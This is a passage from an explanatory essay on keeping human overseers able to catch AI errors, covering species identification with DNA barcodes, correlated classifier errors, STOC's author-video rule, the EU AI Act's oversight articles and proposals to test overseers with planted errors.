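STOC's organisers also want authors to understand their results. For 2027, each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but the author must give the talk and appear in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee worries that people who generate a paper with AI may be unable to answer basic questions about it or say what researchers should try next.

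The closest equivalent to a proof checker in species identification is comparing DNA barcodes. A computer can do it quickly, other people can repeat it, and the result doesn't depend on how the animal looks. But in the study of Volga butterflies, the computer did well only at grouping, and the accuracy of the names depended on how accurately people had identified the reference specimens.

Mathematicians also needed people to vet what the computer was checking, but only for one statement that will stay the same, whereas taxonomists must do it for every species and again whenever someone splits one. When DNA data separate a fly such as *Phora convergens* into two clusters, someone who knows flies must still decide whether these are two species. A project that could get every name from a DNA test would still need such people, for much the same reason that STOC wants authors who understand their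 proofs.

A barcode comparison also needs tissue, which a photograph or a recording doesn't provide. Range and season rules work on any record, but they can only show that an identification is unlikely.

Some code could be checked in the same way as mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs work as intended, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do. A programmer can write one for a sorting routine in a few lines. But people may not agree on what a hospital's booking system should do until they have used it, so much of the reviewer's work would be deciding whether the statement is right.

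### When software is the better checker

The strongest objection to preserving human checkers is that other models, DNA tests or combinations of sensors may soon do the job better, and there is good evidence for it. In 2018 the best program outscored five of nine botanists on French plants. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists with PhDs scored 65% in late 2023, when the best model scored 39%. Models overtook the specialists within about a year. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still listed novel problems among the things people do better, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared four months later.

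Adding a person can even make the result worse. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler software than today's, so the figures may not apply to current models. But if a second model or a DNA test catches more errors than a verifier, a project should use it.

Whether it does depends largely on how independent its errors are. Suppose two classifiers each name 95% of records correctly, and a project accepts a name whenever they agree. The table compares two such pairs, with invented figures for how many errors the second pair shares.

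| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 90.25% | 94% |
| Both give the same wrong name | At most 0.25% | 4% |
| Names the project accepts | At most 90.5% | 98% |
| Accepted names that are wrong | At most 0.3% | 4.1% |

The pair with shared errors has accepted names that are wrong about fifteen times as often, yet it looks like the better system because it agrees more often and leaves fewer records for an expert. The project can't discover this from the rate of agreement, so it needs some records whose species it knows from other evidence.

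Two models trained on iNaturalist's labels will probably share many errors. Using a model from another company may not help much, since GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini showed the same general pattern of weakness on Colombian animals. DNA is a better check on an image classifier, as it was on the midge specialist, provided the names in the DNA library came from a different source than the classifier's labels. The benefit of combining sensors is harder to judge. Fog affects a camera and wind affects a microphone, but the models that interpret them may have learned from names supplied by the same group of users.

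Checkers whose errors are otherwise independent can still use the same outdated name. A model can't suggest *Coendou vossi* if its developers trained it before zoologists described that porcupine, and a DNA library won't include the name until somebody re-examines its specimens. The answer keys for testing AI have similar faults. Margondai and colleagues cite a study that found errors in the keys for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. A model that agreed perfectly with the key would repeat those errors.

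The 2026 research on models that grade other models' answers also relies on human judgement. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and similar papers explain how to correct for a grader's mistakes, but the correction requires answers that people have already labelled, so these papers don't show that a grader can work without people.

For its 2026 conference, STOC tried a more cautious arrangement. Its *Experimental Program* offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini, which could help them find technical mistakes before submitting. An author who understood the proof could judge whether each comment was right. That safeguard is weaker when the author doesn't understand the proof, the problem STOC faced a year later.

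A project that relies on a second model would therefore still need experts to measure how often it repeats the first model's mistakes. If the first model is wrong 5% of the time, finding 100 of its errors takes about 2,000 random checks, or 56 hours at the speed of the reviewer in Olympic National Park. That is feasible for a common bird but much harder for springtails, and the project would have to repeat the work whenever either model changed. Better software can greatly reduce the expert hours needed, but the remaining hours require people who can recognise mistakes that both models make.

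### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in courts and education. It does not list naming wild species as a high-risk use. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely.

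The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum. This rule is the part of the Act most like species verification. It requires more than iNaturalist does, because iNaturalist counts the observer as one of the two people who agree. But the Act doesn't require hiding the software's match from either person, so both could defer to the same wrong answer.

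The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article specifies a test, a minimum amount of unaided practice or a date for retraining. An employer might therefore rely on a qualification that the overseer earned years before the software arrived.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

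The amending law also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Employers must support their staff in learning about AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This doesn't change what Article 26 requires of overseers, though it suggests that legislators were reluctant to make tests compulsory.

The Act's oversight rules may not cover coding and research agents at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. It also argues that the oversight rules suit agents badly, because the point of using an agent is to leave it to work alone.

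### Proposals for keeping overseers competent

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, monitoring means detecting signs of trouble among ordinary output, the same kind of task on which Gan and Gan measure performance with d′. To monitor, an overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs relevant skill, authority, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation.

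Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on this framework on cases in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. They warn that using AI may weaken the expertise needed to oversee it, and they call for long-term investment in that expertise. But they leave open how to sustain the expertise and how to test whether oversight works.

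Mitchell and colleagues go further on both points. They want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, retrain periodically and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. To measure competence, an organisation would plant known errors in the AI's output. An overseer who missed them would take a break, change tasks or retrain. The organisation could also watch for overseers who start approving work more quickly or disagreeing with the AI less often.

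| Source | How to maintain competence | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | No method | No method |
| Article 26 | Requires training, but not its content or frequency | No method |
| Gaube and colleagues | Call for long-term investment, method left open | Left as a research question |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Unaided work, retraining, rotation | Planted errors, review times, rates of disagreement |

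Planted errors look like the most useful of these measures. Quick reviews and low disagreement rates are ambiguous because they may reflect improvements in the AI, while a missed error is direct evidence of a lapse in checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well on the measure. They don't say how many errors to plant, what share an overseer should catch or how often to repeat the test. The reserve formula would also need those figures.

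Mitchell and colleagues' article is a position paper, and some of its evidence is weak. It refers twice to a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues regard that study as suggestive at most, because it had 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. They also cite two reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. Mitchell and colleagues may therefore overstate how much skill people lose to AI. The case for planting errors doesn't depend on skill loss, because an organisation needs to know whether its overseers catch mistakes even if their skill has never declined.

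The postponement gives the EU time to be more specific. Under the amending law, the Commission should have guidance, standards and other measures to support compliance in place before the new dates. A standard could set the share of planted errors that an overseer must catch with the AI's suggestions turned off, and how often the overseer must be tested.
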